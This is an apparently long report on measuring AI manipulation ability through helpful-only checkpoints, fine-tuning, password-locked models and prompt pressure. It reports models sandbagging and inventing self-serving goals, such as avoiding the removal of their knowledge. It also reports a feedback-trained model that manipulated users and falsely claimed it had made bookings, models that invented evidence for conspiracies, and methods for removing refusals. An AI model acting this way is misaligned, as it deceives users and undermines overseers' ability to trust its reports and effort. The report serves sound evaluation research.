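Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often called their harmful answers inappropriate when a user questioned them afterwards. The researchers' own compliance-trained models did so very often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply.

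If a model expresses regret after answering a question in a biology test, the evaluator already has the answer. A manipulation test may run for many turns, and the person who questions the model may be its target. If a participant asks halfway through whether the model is trying to pressure them, a model that was never trained to refuse might still apologise and give up. Its score would then understate its ability, and a grader who read only the opening messages would record a full attempt.

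The researchers also looked for signs that compliant models were hiding distress. They trained probes, which are simple detectors of emotional states in a model's internal activity, on one of the Qwen models. Harmful answers activated the probes for negative emotions such as guilt more than harmless answers did, but they generally activated the probe for calm even more. This is some evidence against a hidden reluctance that would reduce the model's effort.

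#### Agreement and coldness

Most of the existing helpful-only models validated users who expressed delusions. Learning not to refuse harmful requests seems to have generalised into not questioning absurd statements. The effect on a manipulation score would depend on the task. A model that agrees with whatever it hears should be bad at talking a participant out of a firm belief, but good at deepening a suspicion the participant already has. It might also be good at flattery.

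Helpful-only training also made models colder. In one test, a user described a bereavement, a break-up or another difficult situation and then asked an unrelated question. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt that emphasised empathy and compassion restored some warmth.

A less warm model probably builds less rapport, so testing it on romance scams or false friendship would understate what the released model could do. A test using policy debates might be less affected, because persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments closely followed the number of factual claims a speaker made, and a brisk model can make many. An evaluator could instruct the model to be warm, but the test would then also measure how well it follows that instruction.

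#### Instructions the model ignores

The existing helpful-only models still helped with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. The researchers suggest that such a model may comply because its refusal mechanisms are broken, not because it is generally disposed to follow instructions.

A steering prompt that asks for manipulation would probably still work, but the model might also manipulate the comparison group. Suppose an evaluator wants one group of participants to talk to a manipulative model and another to talk to a model that persuades honestly. If the instruction to avoid manipulation has little effect, both groups will see much the same behaviour, and the evaluation will underestimate how much manipulation adds.

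#### Sandbagging

The study repeated an existing sandbagging test in which the model does simple arithmetic after learning that a high score would interfere with a goal in its system prompt. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version reasoned openly that the goal came before accuracy. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less.

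Most manipulation tests give the model a persuasion goal that it can reach only by trying hard, so the same tendency might not reduce effort, and might even increase it. But it would lower the score if the model also came to believe that a strong result would lead the developer to retrain or restrict it.

#### Slanted answers in place of refusals

Alibaba trains its Qwen models not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In a discussion below their summary of the study, the researchers published how often each model refused such questions or answered in the party's framing. These are the rates with reasoning switched on:

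| Model | Refused | Answered in the party's framing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 21.0% | 72.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5, abliterated | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx | 5.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ablation removed every refusal from the Qwen3.5 model, but the model was no more candid because it gave slanted answers instead. The same could happen in a persuasion test. If the evaluator assigned the abliterated model a position critical of the party, it might write fluent text that subtly favoured the party. The evaluator would count no refusals and record a perfect attempt rate, but the model would look unpersuasive on that position and unusually persuasive on the opposite one.

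### What character training repaired

The researchers thought that many of these defects came from teaching a model to stop refusing without teaching it what kind of model it was. They therefore wrote a constitution describing how a coherent helpful-only model behaves, and added conversations about it to the compliance training. For some versions, they also added synthetic documents based on the constitution.

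Both kinds of character training reduced emergent misalignment and regret, and the models still complied with nearly all harmful prompts. The models also became better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers. To check whether the misalignment was only hidden, the researchers asked about power-seeking right after a series of harmful prompts. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models.

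The models still often validated delusions, even though their training included material meant to prevent this. They showed more misalignment and other defects when they answered without reasoning first, which is a concern for any manipulation test that switches reasoning off to get quick replies. When asked directly, the versions trained on synthetic documents often described themselves as ordinary harmless models.

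Those versions sandbagged significantly more often than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones, and reasoned explicitly that doing the task well would hinder their goals. Occasionally they did this when nobody had given them a goal, after inventing one such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge.

An evaluator choosing between the two kinds of character training faces a trade-off. The models trained on synthetic documents very rarely expressed regret, so they should be less likely to stop partway through a long manipulative conversation. The models trained without the documents seem less likely to hold back on purpose. With either kind, a developer who wanted a warm helpful-only model for manipulation tests would probably have to write warmth into the constitution, because the study reports that good behaviours had to be specified one by one and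 did not follow from a general description.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Even a helpful-only model with none of these defects may differ from the released model in skill. One reason is that an instruction-only checkpoint may come from partway through post-training, before the model has learned everything the released version can do. If later training improves the model's planning or its memory for what a person said earlier, the checkpoint's manipulation score will understate the released model's ability.

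Outside testers are especially likely to get an early version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company gave third-party evaluators an early snapshot to test its refusal policy. The card's own results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, so comparing them with the outside findings would mean comparing two different models, though the outside tests concerned refusals rather than manipulation. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, some with harmlessness training and some without.

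The other reason is that a helpful-only model was trained differently, so its score reflects that training as well as the underlying model. Anthropic's influence-campaign test shows why this complicates comparisons. A helpful-only model runs a campaign for several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which ban its accounts and limit how often it can post. It tries to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

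| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 fall in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. A model reaches that tier if it can run deceptive influence operations end to end with less than 10% human oversight, build and exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the model scored close to the test's maximum and its targets were simulations run by Claude, not people. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and its helpful-only version scored between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

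Comparing helpful-only versions with one another is fairer than comparing one with a released model that refuses, but it still assumes that the company's method of making them has the same side effects each time. The three helpful-only Claude models in the 2026 study had quite different defects: some misalignment in Sonnet 4, refusals and regret in Sonnet 4.5, and sandbagging in Opus 4.5. Some of the rise from one generation to the next could therefore come from better helpful-only training rather than greater skill at influence. Tests on simulated targets may also miss defects that people would react to, such as coldness.

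How much the mismatch matters depends on the threat. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals will end up with something like Jinx, including its defects, so a test on a similar model is a reasonable guide. A scammer who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot gets the released model's skill and possibly its warmth, so testing a helpful-only version could understate the danger. The mismatch is most serious for a misaligned model inside an AI company, because the version manipulating the staff would be the one they work with every day.

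An evaluator can estimate how much the helpful-only version and the released model differ in persuasive ability by giving both a harmless task that neither will refuse, such as raising money for a charity. If the released model raises more, the helpful-only version's manipulation score probably understates the released model's ability to manipulate.

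## Training the model further to bring out manipulation

An evaluator who has no checkpoint without refusal training, or who doubts that the available one shows its full ability, can train the model on the tested behaviour. Unlike compliance training, this additional post-training rewards the model for influencing people. If it works, the model stops underperforming and may also get better at influence, so a high score could reflect an ability the model already had or one that the training created.

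### How the training works

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The evaluator collects conversations in which the listener changed their mind and trains the model to reproduce the persuader's side. If *x* is the conversation so far and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the words of the successful reply, training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

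This sum is smallest when the model gives each word of the example a high probability, so training produces a model that talks like the persuaders in the examples. The formula doesn't include the listener's reaction, so the model copies the persuaders' irrelevant habits along with whatever worked.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score can be the measured change in the listener's belief, taken from their ratings before and after. Because measurements on people are slow and expensive, evaluators can also use a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how far a reply will shift the listener's belief. Preference optimisation is a related method that trains the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one more persuasive than the other. Both methods change the model's weights, and reinforcement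 learning in particular may lead the model to tactics that nobody demonstrated.

Evaluators can also leave the model's weights unchanged and select among its replies. At each turn the model writes several candidates, the reward model scores them, and the listener sees only the one with the highest score. The original model could have written any of these replies, but it would hardly ever produce the whole conversation. With 12 candidates per turn and seven turns, the chance of sending the top-scoring candidate every time without selection is 1 in 12⁷, or about one in 36 million. Selection can also hide refusals. If a model refused 80% of the time and its refusals were independent, all 12 candidates would be refusals in only 7% of turns.

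### What training for persuasion achieved

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of these methods. It appeared before the contest with champion debaters. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. As in the debater study, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and the researchers compared them with a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies.

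For the training experiment, the researchers used two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. Another used a reward model, trained on 56,283 further conversations, to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. A third combined the two methods.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
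|---|---|
| Choosing the best reply, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Imitating successful dialogues, open Llama models | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Choosing the best reply, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring arguments to the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 (estimated) |

The 2.32-point gain came on top of a baseline effect of 7.3 points. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore make a small open model as persuasive as a leading company's model from the previous year.

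Finished models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. Yet ordinary post-training had a large effect on this kind of model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, though both were thought to be the same size. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint could miss a change this large even if nobody set out to make the model persuasive.

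A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse pattern. The researchers showed 835 Americans short texts on ten political questions. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that refused a plain instruction to be more persuasive even after refusal ablation. Training it on conspiracy articles made it comply. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then raised average attitude change by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations, but preference optimisation produced no detectable further gain.

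The starting points may explain the difference. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably had more to learn from well-made arguments than models that could already hold a sensible conversation. The preference pairs also came from the same collection as the imitation examples, so they may have contained little new information. The study deserves less weight than the *Science* experiments because it was not preregistered, its participants read texts instead of conversing, and GPT-4, given a persuasive prompt and each reader's personal profile, did no better than a neutral text. But it shows that imitation can work, and that the benefit depends on how well the model performed before.

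### Manipulation or more information?

As in the debater study, persuasive effect rose with the number of checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among the developers' finished models. Some strategies based on psychological theory, including one that recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

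The claims were also less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness lowered accuracy in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. The researchers estimate that a model combining all the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

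False claims would count as manipulation if they caused the persuasion, but the evidence suggests they were mostly a by-product. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims also did not persuade people more once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

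These gains mostly look like persuasion through information, much of it careless. The gain from the reward model is harder to classify. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts, a more agreeable tone or something closer to flattery, which counting claims can't distinguish.

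This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to test manipulation. The reward model favoured belief change by any means, yet the most visible result was that the trained model used more facts. Rewarding influence doesn't guarantee that a model will use manipulative techniques, at least where honest-looking argument works well. To test a claim about manipulation in the narrow sense, the evaluator has to select examples or set rewards specifically for manipulative techniques, or use a task in which facts are little help, such as getting an employee to break a rule they already understand.

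### Recovering an ability that someone hid

To test whether training brings out hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained such models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure a model's true ability by including the password, and they then tried to recover that ability without it.

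The paper distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model exhibits a capability if it reliably does the task well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary isn't. A locked model possesses the capability but doesn't exhibit it, like a chatbot that could manipulate people but normally doesn't.

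On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others. Le, Tan and Williams-King's later work, like *The Elicitation Game*, treats fine-tuning as the method that others should outperform, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted method.

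The method failed in several ways that matter for manipulation:

- Poor demonstrations gave poor results, however many there were. Models that learned from the answers of a weaker model did better than that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level.
- Examples from outside the locked subjects did little to unlock them.
- Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model's visible answers were so bad that it almost never produced a good one to reward.
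- In a small artificial task, models locked from the beginning of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Poor demonstrations may be the most serious of these failures for manipulation. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds the human demonstrators' ability. AI already out-persuades champion debaters in text conversation, so transcripts of human persuaders may now be weak demonstrations. An evaluator who trained a leading model on them might reduce its performance towards the human level and record the result as the model's limit. Successful conversations by other models would probably be better examples, but they would have the same problem if the tested model is stronger than those models.

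The locked models also had a simple rule to unlearn. Real models' restraint about manipulation probably depends on context in more complicated ways, and skill at manipulation can't be marked right or wrong as code can.

### What changing the weights reveals

A prompt can only draw out a hidden ability from the model as it stands, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Training changes the model itself, so it may bring out an ability that no known prompt reaches. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering, which alters a model's weights or its internal activity. The study used 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. The researchers tried to recover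 that knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for some of the best-known unlearning methods. The unmodified model scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
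| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Representation rerouting left most of the knowledge easy to recover, but an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen.

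This makes fine-tuning a useful check even when nobody outside the company can change the model's weights. If a model stays weak after tampering, undiscovered jailbreaks are less likely to make it dangerous. The five exceptions mean the check isn't a guarantee. All the models came from one family, and the experiments covered biology knowledge and refusals, not manipulation.

The results also call for caution because the strongest fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so the models might have relearned some of what they had lost. Relearning is unlikely to be the full explanation, since even one training step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. But the possibility leads to the main objection to training the model further.

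### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Suppose a model moves listeners by 2 points before training and 10 points after. A critic can argue that the training created the manipulative ability that the evaluator then reported as dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that when earlier researchers undid safety training by fine-tuning, it wasn't always clear whether they had brought out a hidden ability or taught it to the model again.

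Further training may teach a model to manipulate rather than bring out an ability it already had, and how much this matters depends on the threat. If an attacker could cheaply teach the ability, it is part of the danger. But a taught ability is weaker evidence about a misaligned model inside the company, because nobody would have given that model the same training. An evaluator can run several checks to distinguish taught abilities from existing ones.

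#### Using very few examples

A model can't learn much about manipulation from a handful of conversations, so a large gain from training on them suggests that it already had the skill. The best evidence on this check comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models, two of which underperformed unless they saw a hidden trigger, and another team tried to identify those two. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of both. Training them only to stop refusing did not, so a model that complies may still not be doing its best.

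But a single demonstration also improved models that weren't underperforming. One harmless model gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, and a small reference model gained the same amount on a set of reasoning problems. On a hacking test, one underperforming model's score rose 13 points with its trigger and about 35 with the demonstration, so most of the demonstration's gain was either new ability or ability that the trigger hadn't brought out.

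In noughts and crosses, most models went from mediocre to nearly perfect play after one demonstration, because their opponent always responded in the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. A model could likewise repeat one successful script to a simulated listener with predictable reactions, and get a high manipulation score without showing any wider ability.

#### Testing on unseen topics

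If a model trained on conversations about housing also becomes more persuasive about immigration, it has learned more than good arguments about housing. A better test of manipulation would change the kind of situation as well as the topic, for example by training the model on charity appeals and testing it on requests to share a password.

If the gains from training transfer to new tasks, the model didn't just memorise the examples, but the training may still have taught it a general skill. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, the harmless reference model gained as much on the reasoning problems from an unrelated coding demonstration as from a demonstration of the reasoning itself. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' failures with examples from outside the locked subjects show that an ability can stay hidden when the training examples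 are too unrelated to it.

#### Training a weaker model in the same way

The evaluator can also give the same training to a model that is very unlikely to have the hidden ability. Say the weaker model goes from 2 points to 4 while the tested model goes from 2 to 10. The comparison is

(10 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 6 points

The weaker model's 2-point gain is a rough estimate of how much the training teaches, so the remaining 6 points may reflect hidden ability. If the weaker model had reached 9, most of the gain would seem to come from teaching.

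The 6 points are closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because stronger models often gain more from the same training. It would also help to train the tested model on harmless persuasion, where it had no reason to hold back. If its score there rises by the same amount, the training probably improved its persuasion in general rather than uncovering ability it had been holding back.

By these standards, the gains in the *Science* experiments look more like improvement than release. The reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations covering all 707 issues, so the gains meet neither the standard of few examples nor that of unseen topics. The Llama models that gained most had only the researchers' general conversational training, so, like instruction-only checkpoints, they had little refusal training to undo. If the method worked mainly by overcoming reluctance, the companies'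 finished models, which had more refusal training, would be expected to gain more, but they gained less.

A method that changes no weights could avoid part of the problem. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) uses a few paired examples to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates honest from locked behaviour, then sets that pattern close to its honest level. Across 11 password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance. The method showed the models no correct answers, so it had much less opportunity to teach them new abilities. The pattern differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so an evaluator who doesn't know the cause may look for the wrong pattern.

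### Learning to please the scorer

Training brings out whatever raises the score, which may not be what works on people. A reward model makes errors, and choosing the highest-scoring reply partly means choosing the reply with the most flattering error. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The expected improvement in real persuasiveness is smaller:

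gain = *r* × 1.63 × *σ*

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and real effect, and *σ* is how much the candidates' real effects differ. With a correlation of 0.3, the true gain is about half a standard deviation, less than a third of what one would expect from the scores alone. The formula also fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation for the small gains in finished models. If all the candidates are similar, *σ* is small and choosing among them gains little.

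Reinforcement learning can go further wrong, because the model can search for replies unlike any the scorer has been given before. Simulated listeners make this search easy, and they may have weaknesses that people don't share. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that the problem is manageable. A 3-billion-parameter model that was trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two others from different companies, though it remained less persuasive than leading models. But all three listeners were language models, so they may have had weaknesses in common.

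In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a safety-trained Llama model for winning approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to manipulate them, though it was never told to. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement. As a booking assistant, it claimed to have made reservations after the booking tool had failed. Google's Gemma 2 models developed similar behaviour.

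This is partly good news for an evaluator, because it shows that reward alone can overcome refusal training, without any examples of manipulation. But the experiments had no human participants, and the simulated users rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. The experiments therefore show that a model will find and exploit a weakness in whoever is scoring it, but they don't show that it would succeed with people. An evaluator who trains a model on simulated listeners should measure its effect on people, or at least on simulated listeners that were not used in training.

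Even a test on people could miss what the model has learned. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. If a model moved 2% of participants by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 1 point, and an evaluator who reported only the average would probably call the model harmless.

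## Using instructions and jailbreaks

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. This is the cheapest of the three routes and often the only one open to outsiders, who need little more than an account with the developer. Dassanayake and colleagues list prompt engineering and jailbreaking as one option, but the two can give very different results. They are easier to compare on a scale of pressure, from a plain request to a jailbreak.

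### The scale of pressure

| What the evaluator gives the model | What a real attempt shows | Who could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request, such as help with a message to win someone over | The model will do this for an ordinary user | Anyone with a chatbot account |
| A persuasive goal to pursue in conversation with another person | The model will work on people for whoever deploys it, by methods it chooses | Anyone who can write a system prompt |
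| A goal and permission to lie or manipulate | An explicit licence doesn't put the model off | The same people, if they are willing to ask openly |
| A goal and a list of techniques | The model can carry out someone else's plan | Anyone who knows the techniques or looks them up |
| A jailbreak | Refusal training was hiding some ability | Anyone who can find or build a jailbreak that works |

If the model tries to manipulate under a given level of pressure from instructions or jailbreaks, anyone who can apply that much pressure could probably get the same behaviour. If it refuses, the evaluator has to apply more pressure or use another method.

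The company that runs a chatbot's website, rather than the user, usually writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt. A scammer with API access therefore probably has an easier job than one using the website, and a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

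Giving the model only a persuasive goal comes closest to the situation of a misaligned model inside an AI company. Such a model would have an aim and choose its own methods, without being given a list of techniques. The match is imperfect because the evaluator supplies the goal, and a model might resist someone else's goal more than one it had formed itself.

### Giving the model a goal

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) gives a model a persuasive goal and counts how often the model pursues it. Kowal and colleagues, at FAR.AI and several universities, built it in 2025 with 600 statements split evenly among six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and clearly harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking.

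For each statement, a second model plays a user whose belief in it starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. The tested model argues with this simulated user for three rounds, and a third model grades whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The main results come from the first round. When the researchers let conversations run to ten rounds, attempts became rarer as the discussion drifted into side topics or flattery, so the first-round rate may overstate how often a model attempts persuasion over a long conversation.

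APE measures propensity. The simulated user's beliefs don't affect the score, which allows researchers to cover subjects they could never ethically test on people.

In 2025 every model argued for the harmless statements every time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused requests on controversial issues or on weakening human control. Refusals varied much more between models for the clearly harmful acts. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with those acts, yet it argued for 59 of them when its goal was to persuade someone else. An evaluator who had tried only the direct requests would have concluded that GPT-4o wouldn't engage with these subjects.

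In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the test on newer models.

| Model | Attempt rate on clearly harmful acts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning effort | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning effort | about 25% |

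GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had also begun to refuse requests about conspiracy theories and weakening human control, but only 15% to 20% of the time. How often a model refuses on the most extreme subjects is therefore a poor predictor of how often it refuses on milder ones, the subjects an evaluator might be allowed to test on people.

Outsiders can run the test using *APE*, a public version on a UK government code site. Begmuratov repeated part of the study as a course project in January 2026 and found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

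The automated grader spots attempts reasonably accurately, agreeing with the majority of three human judges on 84% of messages overall and 77% of messages about clearly harmful acts. Its accuracy on ordinary transcripts is probably higher, because the researchers left obvious refusals out of this comparison and deliberately included many borderline messages. GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful acts ranged from 56% to 65% across five graders, and from 57% to 74% when the simulated user was changed. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore little evidence of a real difference.

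Judging how hard a model is trying is much more difficult. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade at a particular intensity and asked the grader to identify that intensity. The grader was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. This may be partly because GPT-4o didn't vary its effort as instructed, but either way, APE can't tell a half-hearted attempt from a full one.

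### Settings and wording

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Raising it cut Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate from about 90% to about 25%, but changing it made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's failures at high effort would be weaker evidence that it can't manipulate, because it tries less often. But high effort could also make each attempt more skilful, so an evaluator can't just choose the setting with the most attempts.

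Small changes to the prompt can also matter, though less. The standard APE prompt includes a sentence presenting the conversation as research and another urging the model to try as hard as it can. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate fell to 75%. By contrast, GPT-4o and a small Llama model behaved much the same whether the prompt cast them as an online debater, a peer supporter, a social media influencer or a campaign strategist.

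Developers also change the model itself. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, and the last version's attempt rate on violence and the sexual abuse of minors was about 50 percentage points lower than an earlier version's. Kowal and colleagues had reported their results to Google between those two releases. Gemini 3 Pro reversed the improvement. An attempt rate reported without the exact model version, date and reasoning setting is hard to interpret and may be impossible to reproduce.

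Language can matter too. Begmuratov noticed that safety training held up less well when small models worked in Uzbek. An English-language test could therefore overstate how often such models refuse in other languages.

### Giving permission to lie

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what instructions alone can achieve with real people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The experiments had no control group, so the researchers relied on earlier findings that an unrelated conversation barely changes such beliefs.

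The fourth experiment used four leading models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence. These are the results for the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory:

| Model | Complied | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
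| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Prompting alone, without a jailbreak, was enough for three of the four models. The subject and the task seem to make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme acts in APE, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories nearly every time, and Claude Opus 5 refused to run Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns. An evaluator using only plain instructions could not measure a current Claude model's ability to run such campaigns.

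GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in 15.6%. Its score was −14.0 because it persuaded people against the theory, which lowered their belief. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 can change minds, but it doesn't show how well the model could promote a conspiracy theory if it tried.

Some models used their permission to lie much more than others. The share of claims that were false was about half as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude had the largest effect of the three. This fits the earlier finding that false claims persuade people no better than true ones. Permission to lie may still be worth including, because it removes a possible reason for the model to hold back.

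#### The effect of asking for the truth

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to promote the theories using only accurate arguments. Its average effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, and part from weaker persuasion when it complied. If *a* is the attempt rate, *e*₁ the average effect when the model tries and *e*₀ the average effect when it doesn't, then

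average effect = *a* × *e*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *e*₀

GPT-4o complied in 85.2% of conversations. In the others it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Putting in those numbers gives

4.55 = 0.852 × *e*₁ + 0.148 × (−14.4)

so *e*₁ is about 7.8 points. This agrees with Costello and colleagues' own estimate that the complying conversations kept 64% of the unrestricted effect.

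An evaluator who analysed only the compliant attempts would still have missed about a third of GPT-4o's persuasive ability. This loss came from an instruction favouring accuracy, which the researchers had deliberately added to the prompt. A developer could train a similar preference into a model, and the loss would then occur in every test with nothing in the prompt to explain it.

The score would also depend on what the evaluator meant to measure. GPT-4o could mislead people without making false claims. In the experiment that required accuracy, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy by about 5 points, probably because the model selected suggestive facts and left out their context. Most definitions would count this as manipulation, but checking individual claims won't catch it.

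### The same models on different tasks

A model that manipulates readily in one test may not do so in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 scenarios with models they label Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the technical appendix lists the API names of older versions for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is unclear which versions of those two they tested.

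The scenarios come from six tasks:

- In a village game, six players decide how much to put into a shared pool and how much to keep.
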